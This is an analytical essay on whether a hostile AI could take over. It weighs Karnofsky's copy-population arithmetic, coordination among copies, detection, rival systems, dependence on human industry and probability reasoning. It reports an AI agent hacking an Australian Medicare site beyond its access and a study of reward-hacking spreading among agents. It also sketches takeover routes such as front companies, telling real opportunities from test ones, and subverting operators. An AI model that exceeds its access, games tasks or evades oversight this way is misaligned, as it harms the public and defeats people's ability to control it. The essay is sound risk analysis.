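If extra intelligence brings less power than the early takeover stories assumed, AIs might instead gain power through their numbers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is based on this idea. Training an AI model, which means building it from data, takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained a system that could do a remote worker's job would therefore own enough machines to run a great many copies of it.

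Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as a guide to the computing power AI would need. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. The calculation has three steps:

- Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work.
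- A year has about 32 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year.

That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each machine. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about those humans, and should worry about the AIs for the same reason.

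The division is correct, but the result depends on two uncertain numbers. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training would take about ten times the computing power the report expected to be available in 2036. Using the report's figures for both would give 3 million copies. He replies that the report's central estimates, taken together, would favour his argument, because they imply a later system that takes even more computing power to train. At 2021 prices, roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, the training would also have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if computing became thirty times cheaper, only a government or a very rich company could pay for it, and a government that had spent so much would probably want soldiers to guard the system.

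It is also unclear what 300 million new workers would do. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have no jobs ready for them and nobody to supervise them. Copies could manage other copies, which would help a good deal. But a new medicine still needs trials, and a new machine needs a factory, so many of the copies would soon be waiting for people to do the physical work. The world has many times more researchers than in 1950, but rich countries' economies don't grow any faster. Extra copies would help most with work that divides into separate pieces, such as reading every contract in a country or writing to every voter.

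In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 2022 figure. Even the best of these models still fall short of professionals on most freelance projects, so they can't yet do everything a remote worker can. But they have come much closer than Karnofsky's figure implied they would with so little computing power.

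If human-level AI takes less compute to train, it arrives sooner, but this method then gives a smaller first population. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs, 10²⁶ operations would keep only about 30,000 copies working for a year, fewer than the number of employees at many large companies. This estimate is probably too low, because AI companies own much more hardware than a single training run needs and use the rest for experiments and customers.

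Running costs are also falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, the budget for 30,000 copies would cover about 66 million after three years and more than 800 million after four. So Karnofsky's population could still appear, but several years after the first human-level system instead of on the same day. By then other companies would have similar populations.

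### Would the copies act together?

Many copies are less useful than the same number of different people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 10,000 forecasters made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would make the typical error 100 times smaller. But if four-fifths of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, such as the data they all learned from, averaging would reduce the typical error by at most about 11 per cent, however many forecasters there were.

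The copies might, however, cooperate unusually well. Karnofsky compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. The copies would do their jobs for years, grow more numerous and wait. He suggests they could open email accounts and write to one another, so they would not need a secret channel.

Identical minds can still have conflicting goals. If two copies of a person each want the last seat on a bus, they will quarrel over it. Likewise, if each copy of an AI cares about completing its own task, or about its own score, a copy negotiating for a buyer and a copy negotiating for a seller are opponents. Copies would readily join a revolt only if they all wanted the same result in the world and didn't mind which of them achieved it.

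*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how large groups of agents behave. Vaid ran 17 experiments on how cheating on tasks spreads, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to stop the others, and they went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

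These figures are alarming for anyone who plans to run thousands of agents, but they show agents copying each other's cheating rather than conspiring. Drivers likewise tend to speed up when they see others speeding, without any common plan. Each of Vaid's agents could copy its neighbour and benefit at once on its own task. Conspirators have to give up immediate benefits for a shared result later, divide the work, keep quiet and behave well until the right moment. Agents that cheat as soon as they see another agent do it would be bad at holding off that long.

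Contagion could still make a conspiracy easier to start. A plotter would not have to win over 30,000 copies one by one if most of them followed the first few they saw join. Like the officers deciding whether to obey a new president, each copy would act on what it expected the others to do, but it could predict them better than an officer can predict his colleagues, by considering what it would do in their place. If all the copies saw the same opportunity, they might act together without exchanging messages.

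The people in charge can also use the copies' similarity. A company can show one copy a fake opportunity to rebel, and if the copy takes it, the company learns something about all the others. It can repeat the test thousands of times with small changes, which no government could do with its officers. The test works only while the copies can't tell a fake opportunity from a real one, and a copy clever enough to organise a revolt might well be able to tell the difference.

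## Discovery, rival systems and dependence on human industry

Even if the copies pass every test their company sets, agree on a plan and start to carry it out, people may notice what they are doing, other AI systems may oppose them, and the workers who keep their machines running may stop work. Stories that allow an army of robots or a miraculous invention tend to pass over these problems quickly, because either could solve all three at once, but a scenario that rules out both has to address them.

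### Would people switch it off?

Mowshowitz expects that people who discovered a hostile superintelligence would argue about it and keep making money from it. He compares humanity to the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which politicians and television presenters argue about a comet until it hits the Earth. The more hopeful view is that people would put aside their quarrels and turn the superintelligence off.

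The history of the ozone layer supports both sides. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the layer. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut production of the gases. People delayed for 11 years when they had only a theory, then acted fairly fast once scientists had found the hole and manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. A takeover by purchase and persuasion might never produce evidence as visible as the hole.

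The system could hardly keep everything secret, though. Suppose it ran 200 front companies, and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposure every year. The chance that all of them would stay hidden for five years is about one in 23,000. But police who raided one of the companies would find an odd owner and some forged papers, and would most likely treat the case as ordinary fraud unless somebody connected it with the others.

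Governments would probably find it hard to trace an attack to an AI system. RAND, an American research organisation, asked participants to play senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists establishing who was behind the attack as one of their key needs. Officials who guessed wrong might retaliate against a foreign country, which would leave both governments too busy with each other to look for the system.

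A government that correctly guessed a rogue AI was at work would still have to respond. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that could in principle work quickly without waiting for everyone to agree: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI to fight the rogue system. Either of the first two would also cut off hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so a government would need to be very sure of its facts before using them, and the third would require it to trust another AI.

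It may be impossible to erase every copy, but it may also be unnecessary. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers, and many still carried it years later. However, a group of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses it was supposed to get orders from, and its makers never got much use out of it. A superintelligence could look for other ways to send orders. It would also need far better hardware than a worm does, though people disagree about how much it would need. The copies could hide almost anywhere if one chip could run a mind as capable as a person's, but if each copy needed thousands of closely linked chips, inspectors would have a fairly short list of buildings to visit.

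Karnofsky expects the AIs to get round this by recruiting human allies to rent the buildings for them. On paper the site would be ordinary private property. People would know that the AIs there wanted independence and were doing some unethical things, but the scale of the threat might stay unclear until people were reluctant to attack, as they are with many small countries now. This seems believable for a while, but the site would need a great deal of electricity, and the company selling it would know where it was going.

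### Ninety-two days

An incident in Australia gives some evidence of how quickly people notice an AI doing something it shouldn't. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for the company. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it broke into a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

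| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
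| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The government learned of the breach from the agent's owner, which had found it only by reviewing old records. A government inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but had not designed them to recognise a novel incident of this kind. It warned that more incidents are likely.

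Once it came, the response was quick by political standards. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator that can impose large penalties. The government may also make it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. But the legislation is not due until 2027, and OpenAI released new models in the meantime.

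Commercial pressure probably explains some of this. An expert commenting on a different OpenAI agent incident told Scimex, a science news service, that the real story was economics, geopolitics and governance. OpenAI was preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing, and a Chinese competitor was claiming to have a better model.

Mowshowitz could fairly cite all this as an example of delay. It is weak evidence about a shutdown, because a government may respond very differently to a larger breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", but described its direct implications as minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access to the site. The agent was looking for figures on medical spending, and its owner could stop it at any time, so nobody had much reason to demand that all its copies be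 shut down.

The case is better evidence about detection. If an agent with no apparent plan to hide could go unnoticed for weeks, one that was trying to hide should go unnoticed for longer. But the breach has made companies and governments more watchful, so the next agent may be found sooner.

### What people tell pollsters

American opinion offers some support for the hopeful view. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of US adults held that opinion, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. A September poll by Quinnipiac, one of five surveys that Our World in Data compared, found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So a government that warned of a dangerous AI would not first have to persuade most voters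 that one could exist.

On the other hand, more than a billion people use AI. People lose nothing by telling a pollster that the technology is moving too fast, but switching off a system that runs a hospital's appointments or a small firm's accounts costs somebody a lot of money. The attachment some users showed to GPT-4o suggests that a few would object to a shutdown even without a financial reason. None of these pollsters asked people what they would give up to stop an actual hostile system.

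*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A system looking for somewhere to run its copies would presumably start where it was welcome. If only the nervous countries joined a shutdown, the system might move to data centres elsewhere.

### How long would a lead last?

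A second superintelligence could be a much greater obstacle to the first than voters. It might trace money through the front companies, compare the advice that different ministers were getting and explain to a general why his correspondent wanted him to move his troops. It could do this as fast as the first system could act. It might not need to be quite as clever, because the police, the courts and the owners of the power stations would be on its side. A balance of power could block a takeover in this way, because a system seeking world power would have to win against everyone else combined, including other AI systems.

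Mowshowitz's ten-step plan depends on preventing rivals because the other steps take time. He was pleased that people objected to this step most often, and concluded that it was the only single step really worth arguing about.

Present-day AI gives little reason to expect one system to hold a long lead. In late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now led its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In November it put an OpenAI model in second place and gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that is harder to do well on by memorising facts, in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, models from two companies had passed 70 per cent on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of them. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent and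 GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent.

Not every developer has kept up with the leaders. Meta's Muse Wonder scored only 44 on the Intelligence Index, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. The leading laboratories also all have stronger models than those they sell, and public rankings don't show how far ahead these private models are. Even so, the visible gaps are only months long, and the plans described so far need years.

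Selling the benefits of a lead also makes the lead harder to keep. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A superintelligence that earned money by answering questions would, to some extent, be helping to train its competitors. It could limit this by answering fewer questions, but it would then earn less.

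This might change if progress suddenly sped up. A system that could improve AI faster than anyone else might turn a three-month lead into the equivalent of several years before the others caught up. Mowshowitz's system can't do this, because it isn't allowed to improve itself.

A system could also try to stop rivals by supporting a campaign for strict limits on AI development, with an exemption for the company running the system. The polls show that many people already want such limits for good reasons of their own, so the system's allies would be sincere and its help would be hard to spot. But the limits would have to bind both the United States and China, and a treaty strict enough to stop every rival would probably require inspections of the system's own data centre too.

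### When rivals make a deal

Rivals don't always protect the weak from one another. In the eighteenth century Poland survived partly because Russia, Prussia and Austria were each wary of the others growing too strong. Then they agreed to divide Poland among themselves, in three rounds between 1772 and 1795, which ended the Polish state but largely preserved the balance of power among the three.

Karnofsky has a similar fear. He thinks that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them, the outcome will depend mainly on how strong all the AIs are compared with all the humans, and little on how many companies or governments own the AIs.

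Whether rival systems would cooperate depends on what each could get by refusing. Suppose several equal systems could join a plot and share the world equally if it succeeded, or get nothing if it failed. Any of them could instead report the plot, and its owners would reward it with a tenth of what it wanted. With two systems, each would get half the world, so joining would be the better choice if the plot had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. With five, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. With ten, joining would never be better than reporting. Adding more systems also makes it more likely that one of them would reveal the plot.

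These numbers are invented, and the result changes if the systems want different things. Two systems that both want every computer on Earth have to split them, but if one wants computers and the other wants farmland, each may get nearly everything it cares about. The reward for reporting is also uncertain. If an AI exposed a plot, its frightened owners might switch it off along with the others, and an AI that expected this would have a strong reason to keep quiet. People could improve their odds by making a believable promise to treat informers well.

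The conspirators would also have trouble trusting one another. Once they had beaten the humans, the strongest could turn on the rest, as the Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them take Mexico. No court would enforce the conspirators' agreement, and the models in the vending-machine tests failed to keep to a minimum price for snacks. AIs may find better ways to prove their intentions than people have, perhaps by letting one another inspect their workings, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

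A balance of power works best if there are many systems with conflicting aims and people listen to the ones that raise the alarm. It works badly if two companies own all the strong systems and trained them in much the same way. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for building defences against takeover despite the difficulty. Defences that could stop a superintelligence during an attack would also protect people from a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company that controlled one.

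### Chips, electricity and repairs

A system with no rivals would still need people to replace failed parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Slightly more than half of these faults came from the chips or their memory. If each of those had ruined a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. Without replacements, half would be gone in a little over seven years. The real losses are probably lower, because restarting a machine clears many faults.

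New chips are harder to get than spare parts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced processors. Electricity is more urgent than either chips or spare parts, because a data centre can run for years on its old chips, but its emergency generators usually have only enough fuel for a day or two.

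Some people who think a takeover is possible believe that these facts make it much slower and more expensive than the classic stories suggest. A system that wrecked the economy to get rid of its opponents would also wreck the industry it needed in order to grow. On this view, even escaping would be foolish, since few places outside the AI companies have enough closely linked hardware to run the system. It would do better to stay in its owner's data centre and quietly subvert the people who ran it. This would give those people more time to catch it, and something to bargain with. Whether a takeover would take four weeks or ten years matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent one.

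Their opponents reply with a scenario in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as a great human scientist on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and use the parts to build or mend other robots. Solar panels last for about 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust, so the AI would have plenty of time to restart chip manufacture. It could also use simpler methods than people do, because today's supply chain is designed to be cheap. Slow, simple chip-printing machines would be enough if the AI could fill square kilometres of warehouses with them.

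One sceptic at first objected that the power stations would fail within weeks, then accepted that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild industry, though slowly and with difficulty. The same sceptic had guessed that an AI that took over before automating the economy might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Nobody has good grounds for a figure like that. Both sides think an AI with some robots could eventually manage without people. They disagree mainly about how long that would take and how likely the AI would be to break down first.

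The example also breaks the rules of the restricted scenario, because the robots belong to the system. A purely intellectual system has to persuade or pay people to build its robots. It becomes self-sufficient only when those robots can mine, manufacture and repair everything it uses, including the robots.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would come next, and with current physical technology they might double in number about once a year. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024. If that number doubled every year, it would match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in nine to ten years. But most existing robots are arms bolted to a factory floor and cannot do the work of an electrician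 or a miner.

People would have to cooperate during all those years. They might do so willingly, since each new factory would make somebody rich and governments already compete to attract factories. A restricted scenario therefore doesn't need to explain how the system forces people to automate their own jobs, but it does need to explain why nobody stops the work when its purpose becomes clear, or why that purpose never becomes clear.

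### Ruling without replacing

Dependence on human labour may be a weaker defence than it looks, because every ruler in history has depended on other people's work. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, a post that let him decide who got other jobs, and he spent most of the decade making and breaking alliances. Other people had already won the civil war and organised its supplies. By 1929 he dominated the country, though he could not have run its factories and railways by himself.

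Workers can sometimes bring down a ruler. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and its members called for a general strike. Millions of people stopped work, ministry officials refused to follow Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. A superintelligence with no troops might well fall faster.

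But the workers who went on strike against Kapp in 1920 knew whom they were opposing, had a lawful government to restore and needed to hold out for less than a week. In occupied Europe during the Second World War, most people went on working for wages whatever they thought of the Germans, because their families had to eat. A system that governed through ordinary ministers and paid wages on time might give people much less reason to strike than Kapp did. A strike that cut power to its data centres could also cut power to the strikers' homes, unless the few people who worked in the data centres were willing to act alone.

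So the need for workers doesn't rule out world power, but it limits what a ruler can do with that power. The system would have to keep the workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to work, and hide anything that would make them stop. It could still decide which wars they fought and which computers they built. If it also used its power to automate industry, this limit would weaken every year.

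RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI concerns a much more extreme outcome. Vermeer, who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explained in Scientific American that the team began as sceptics. They asked whether an AI could kill every person through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to. The collapse of society did not count. They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible.

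Human extinction is hard to cause partly because there are so many people in so many places. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors, more than enough to continue the species. The study also found that an AI trying to cause extinction would need to be able to survive without human labour to maintain it.

Some readers took little comfort from this. A nuclear winter that a few people survived would still be the worst thing that had ever happened, even though it would not count as extinction. The study also barely addresses whether an AI could rule. A system could hold world power for a century without killing anyone, and it would have good reason to keep people alive as long as it depended on human workers such as electricians.

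## What such stories can and cannot show

Every route described so far has at least one step that nobody knows how to fill in, most often the one in which the system stops its rivals. The people who tell these stories aren't much troubled by this, because they rarely expect a particular route to come true. They use the story as a premise in an argument about systems that would not have to follow the stories' rules.

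### The argument from the handicapped case

The argument runs as follows:

1. A free and hostile superintelligence could gain world power even without force of its own, miracle technology or mind control.
2. A system without those handicaps could do everything the handicapped one could do, and other things as well.
3. Having more options would not make it less likely to win.
4. So a free and hostile superintelligence without the handicaps could gain world power too.

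The argument is like betting on a boxer with both hands free because he has won with one tied behind his back. The second premise is true almost by definition, but the third holds only if lifting the restrictions on the AI doesn't also lift them for its opponents. Mowshowitz's AI has no nanotechnology, but neither do its opponents, and if nanotechnology were feasible, some of them would presumably be working on it too. The cleverer side would probably still gain most from a wider choice of weapons, but that is an extra assumption that the restricted story doesn't test.

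Even if someone shows that the handicapped system would lose, they have shown very little about a system with more options.

People who fear AI often don't explain how it would gain power. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of premises. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, AI becomes vastly more capable, pursues goals that don't match human welfare, gathers resources and displaces humanity. Six more chains, from four speakers, go from a large gap in intelligence to the conclusion that people could not control the AI. A restricted scenario is an attempt to describe how that gap would lead to the loss of control.

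How much it can fill in depends on what "could" means in the first premise.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Takeover is possible | At least one route exists whose steps could all succeed together |
| Takeover is likely if a hostile superintelligence gets free | The system would try, and would win more often than not against people and rival systems |
| Takeover is likely overall | All of this, and it is also likely that someone builds such a system, that it is hostile and that it gets free |

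One good story is enough to support the first conclusion. The second needs probabilities. An unknown candidate could win a presidential election on write-in votes, for example, but no party plans for it because it is so unlikely. The third needs evidence about matters that takeover stories usually assume.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the earlier steps held. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that they would have strong reasons to. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, a 65 per cent chance that some dangerous ones would seek power on a large scale, a 40 per cent chance that they would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that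 this would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give a probability of about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

A takeover story bears mostly on the fifth number. If a perfect story raised that number from 40 to 100 per cent, the total would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. The story would still have to explain why the loss of control was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might lose control for a time and recover it.

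*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) mentions a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. Among those who had thought about the question a lot, it was 9 per cent. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 99 per cent. Accepting a takeover story would not bring someone who started with Carlsmith's numbers close to 99 per cent, so most of that disagreement must be about whether people can build safe systems.

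### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics sometimes reject a plan because it has many steps. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 35 per cent chance. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the plan has an 11 per cent chance. A reader could therefore find every step probable and still expect the plan to fail.

Steps are rarely independent, however, because one fact about the world can affect many of them. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the mistake with the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two baby sons had died suddenly. An expert witness at her trial squared the odds of one such death in a family like hers, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. But brothers share genes and a home, so a second death is much more likely after a first. The jury convicted her of murder in 1999, and the Court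 of Appeal overturned the verdict in 2003.

In a takeover plan, the shared fact might be whether intelligence is decisive, so that a superintelligence nearly always finds a way round an obstacle. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that it is. If so, each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and if not, 60 per cent. The average chance for a step is then 73 per cent, and multiplying ten of those gives about 4 per cent. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

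0.35 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.65 × 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The plan succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, six times the rate that simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of that comes from the first case, in which all ten steps succeed 74 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent in the second.

Each success is evidence that intelligence is decisive, so it should raise the reader's estimate for the steps that follow.

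| Steps that have already succeeded | Chance that intelligence is decisive | Chance that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 73% |
| 1 | 47% | 77% |
| 3 | 69% | 86% |
| 5 | 86% | 92% |
| 9 | 98% | 96% |

Few people who give the first step a 73 per cent chance would give the last step 96 per cent, so their overall estimate comes out too low. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50 per cent chance at each. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks that people who forecast this way don't imagine how much the early successes would have taught them, forget that there may be other ways to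 reach a stage, and avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent.

He also attacked the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his figures already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there multiplied stages all the time. Multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, and a storyteller who wants a high total can choose bad numbers as easily as a sceptic can.

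Splitting the future into cases also raises the question of how to average them. *Dissolving AI Risk* gave a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 35 per cent, but its headline figure was about 1.6 per cent because it used the geometric mean, which very low numbers pull down sharply. Commenters rightly disputed this choice. The dangerous cases alone contribute at least 7.6 per cent of 35 per cent, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall risk, which is already more than the headline figure. In the ten-step example, the geometric mean would be about 3 per cent, although 26 of every 100 such worlds would end in takeover.

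### More than one route

An argument that relies on a long chain of events looks less fragile if several different chains could lead to disaster. Sotala describes AI risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several possible events would be enough for disaster. In one of his scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI. The AI never escapes, but its code, which is too complicated for people to understand, quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. In another, many weaker systems attack early because each expects a stronger rival to appear if it waits. These scenarios have so little in common that a good objection to one may not apply to the other, though only the first ends with a dominant power.

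Suppose there are five routes to power, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. If they all depend on the same uncertain fact and nothing else, it is still 10 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence is decisive, in which case each route independently works half the time, and that otherwise none works. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is about 19 per cent. Adding more such routes could not raise it above 20 per cent.

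The chance reaches even 19 per cent only if the system can try all five routes, and a failed attempt to seize a government might well be its last. Having several routes helps most if the system can find out which one is open before it commits.

Long lists of routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each route can greatly inflate the total. For instance, ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give about a 10 per cent chance that at least one works. A reader who puts each at 5 per cent, because 1 per cent sounds dismissive, will get about 40 per cent.

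*AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that any event can be described either as a chain of conditions that must all hold or as a list of alternative routes, so the choice of description doesn't show how likely the event is. It estimates a 5.25 per cent chance of disaster from the first AI project to reach human-level general ability, by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions: the AI has a motive to take over (35 per cent), its makers fail to align it with human aims (25 per cent), it gets access to the world (75 per cent) and it is strong enough to win (80 per cent). The estimate for all projects together is about 25 per cent, because there will be many of them. If each project independently carried the same 5.25 per cent risk, five or six would be enough to reach that total. The essay predicts that later projects will be safer as people learn, though a method of control that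 works on weak systems might fail on strong ones.

### Who writes the next step?

Professionals also fall for the conjunction fallacy, which Yudkowsky warned of when he told his protein story. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, although both can't happen unless the suspension does.

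A takeover story may well have the same effect. The courier and the vials make the end of the world easy to picture, and a reader may then think it likely for that reason alone.

But a reader can also learn from a detailed story. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland should perhaps have raised their estimate for a suspension after hearing about it, because Poland was one way a suspension could happen. Similarly, someone who believed that a program could do nothing without hands has good reason to change their mind on hearing that it could hire people. That reader should raise their estimate for takeover in general, and give the particular story only a small part of that estimate.

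A more serious problem is that an author can always write a way past the next obstacle. If the bank closes the account, the system opens another, and if a general refuses, it finds a second general. Such stories now take very little work to produce. *GPT-5 writing a Singularity scenario* praises one that is more than 95 per cent AI-written. One reader wondered why other companies and countries didn't copy the system in that story, so the AI author seems to have neglected rivals much as human authors do.

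Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote the stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* because people who hear that AI might kill everyone often ask "But how?" They sort such disasters by whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, whether the killer is a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. These categories cover every case, which makes the set look more complete than it is, because one story in each category doesn't show how likely that category is. The stories about accidental extinction, states and companies rely on huge numbers of robots or drones. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities that people can avoid, and hope that discussing them openly will make prevention easier.

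The rules of a restricted scenario limit the author somewhat by forbidding the easiest next steps. A better check would be to have someone else write the opponents' moves, a little like RAND's exercise with officials facing a rogue AI. A banker, a police officer and a rival AI company would probably challenge a storyteller much more than readers do.

Defenders often reply to criticism, correctly, that refuting one route refutes only that route. If every laboratory checked DNA orders for dangerous sequences, a story that depended on a careless laboratory would fail, but the stories of the adviser and the Omegas' company would be unaffected. Closing one route is still worth doing, and *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests such checks, along with much better computer security.

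The reply becomes too easy when people use it against every objection. Some objections apply to a single trick, but others, such as the need to prevent rivals or to keep the electricity on, apply to nearly all routes. If twenty careful authors tried to write routes within these restrictions and all got stuck at the same step, that would be evidence that a twenty-first route would fail there too.

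### Playing without a queen

People can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur, without knowing his moves, because he has played thousands of recorded games under rules that never change. Chess officials use those games to calculate a rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Comparing a superintelligence to Carlsen is supposed to make the story of its takeover unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't give the same basis for prediction, because no system has a rating for taking over the world.

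Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, is a closer comparison for a system with no body. For *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur with a rating of roughly 1,100 played the program Stockfish, which had an estimated rating of 3,549. The ratings implied that the amateur would win about one in 1.3 million games on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Stockfish won about half the games it started without two bishops. When it started without one rook, it won or drew about 50 games before the amateur beat it.

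This seemed to show that a modest advantage in resources could outweigh an enormous advantage in skill. Then the developers of another program, Leela, trained it to play with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), Leela without a queen performs at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700, depending on how long the human has to think. The upper figure is grandmaster strength. Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, whereas Leela avoids exchanging pieces and trains against programs that imitate human players, so it learns which mistakes people make.

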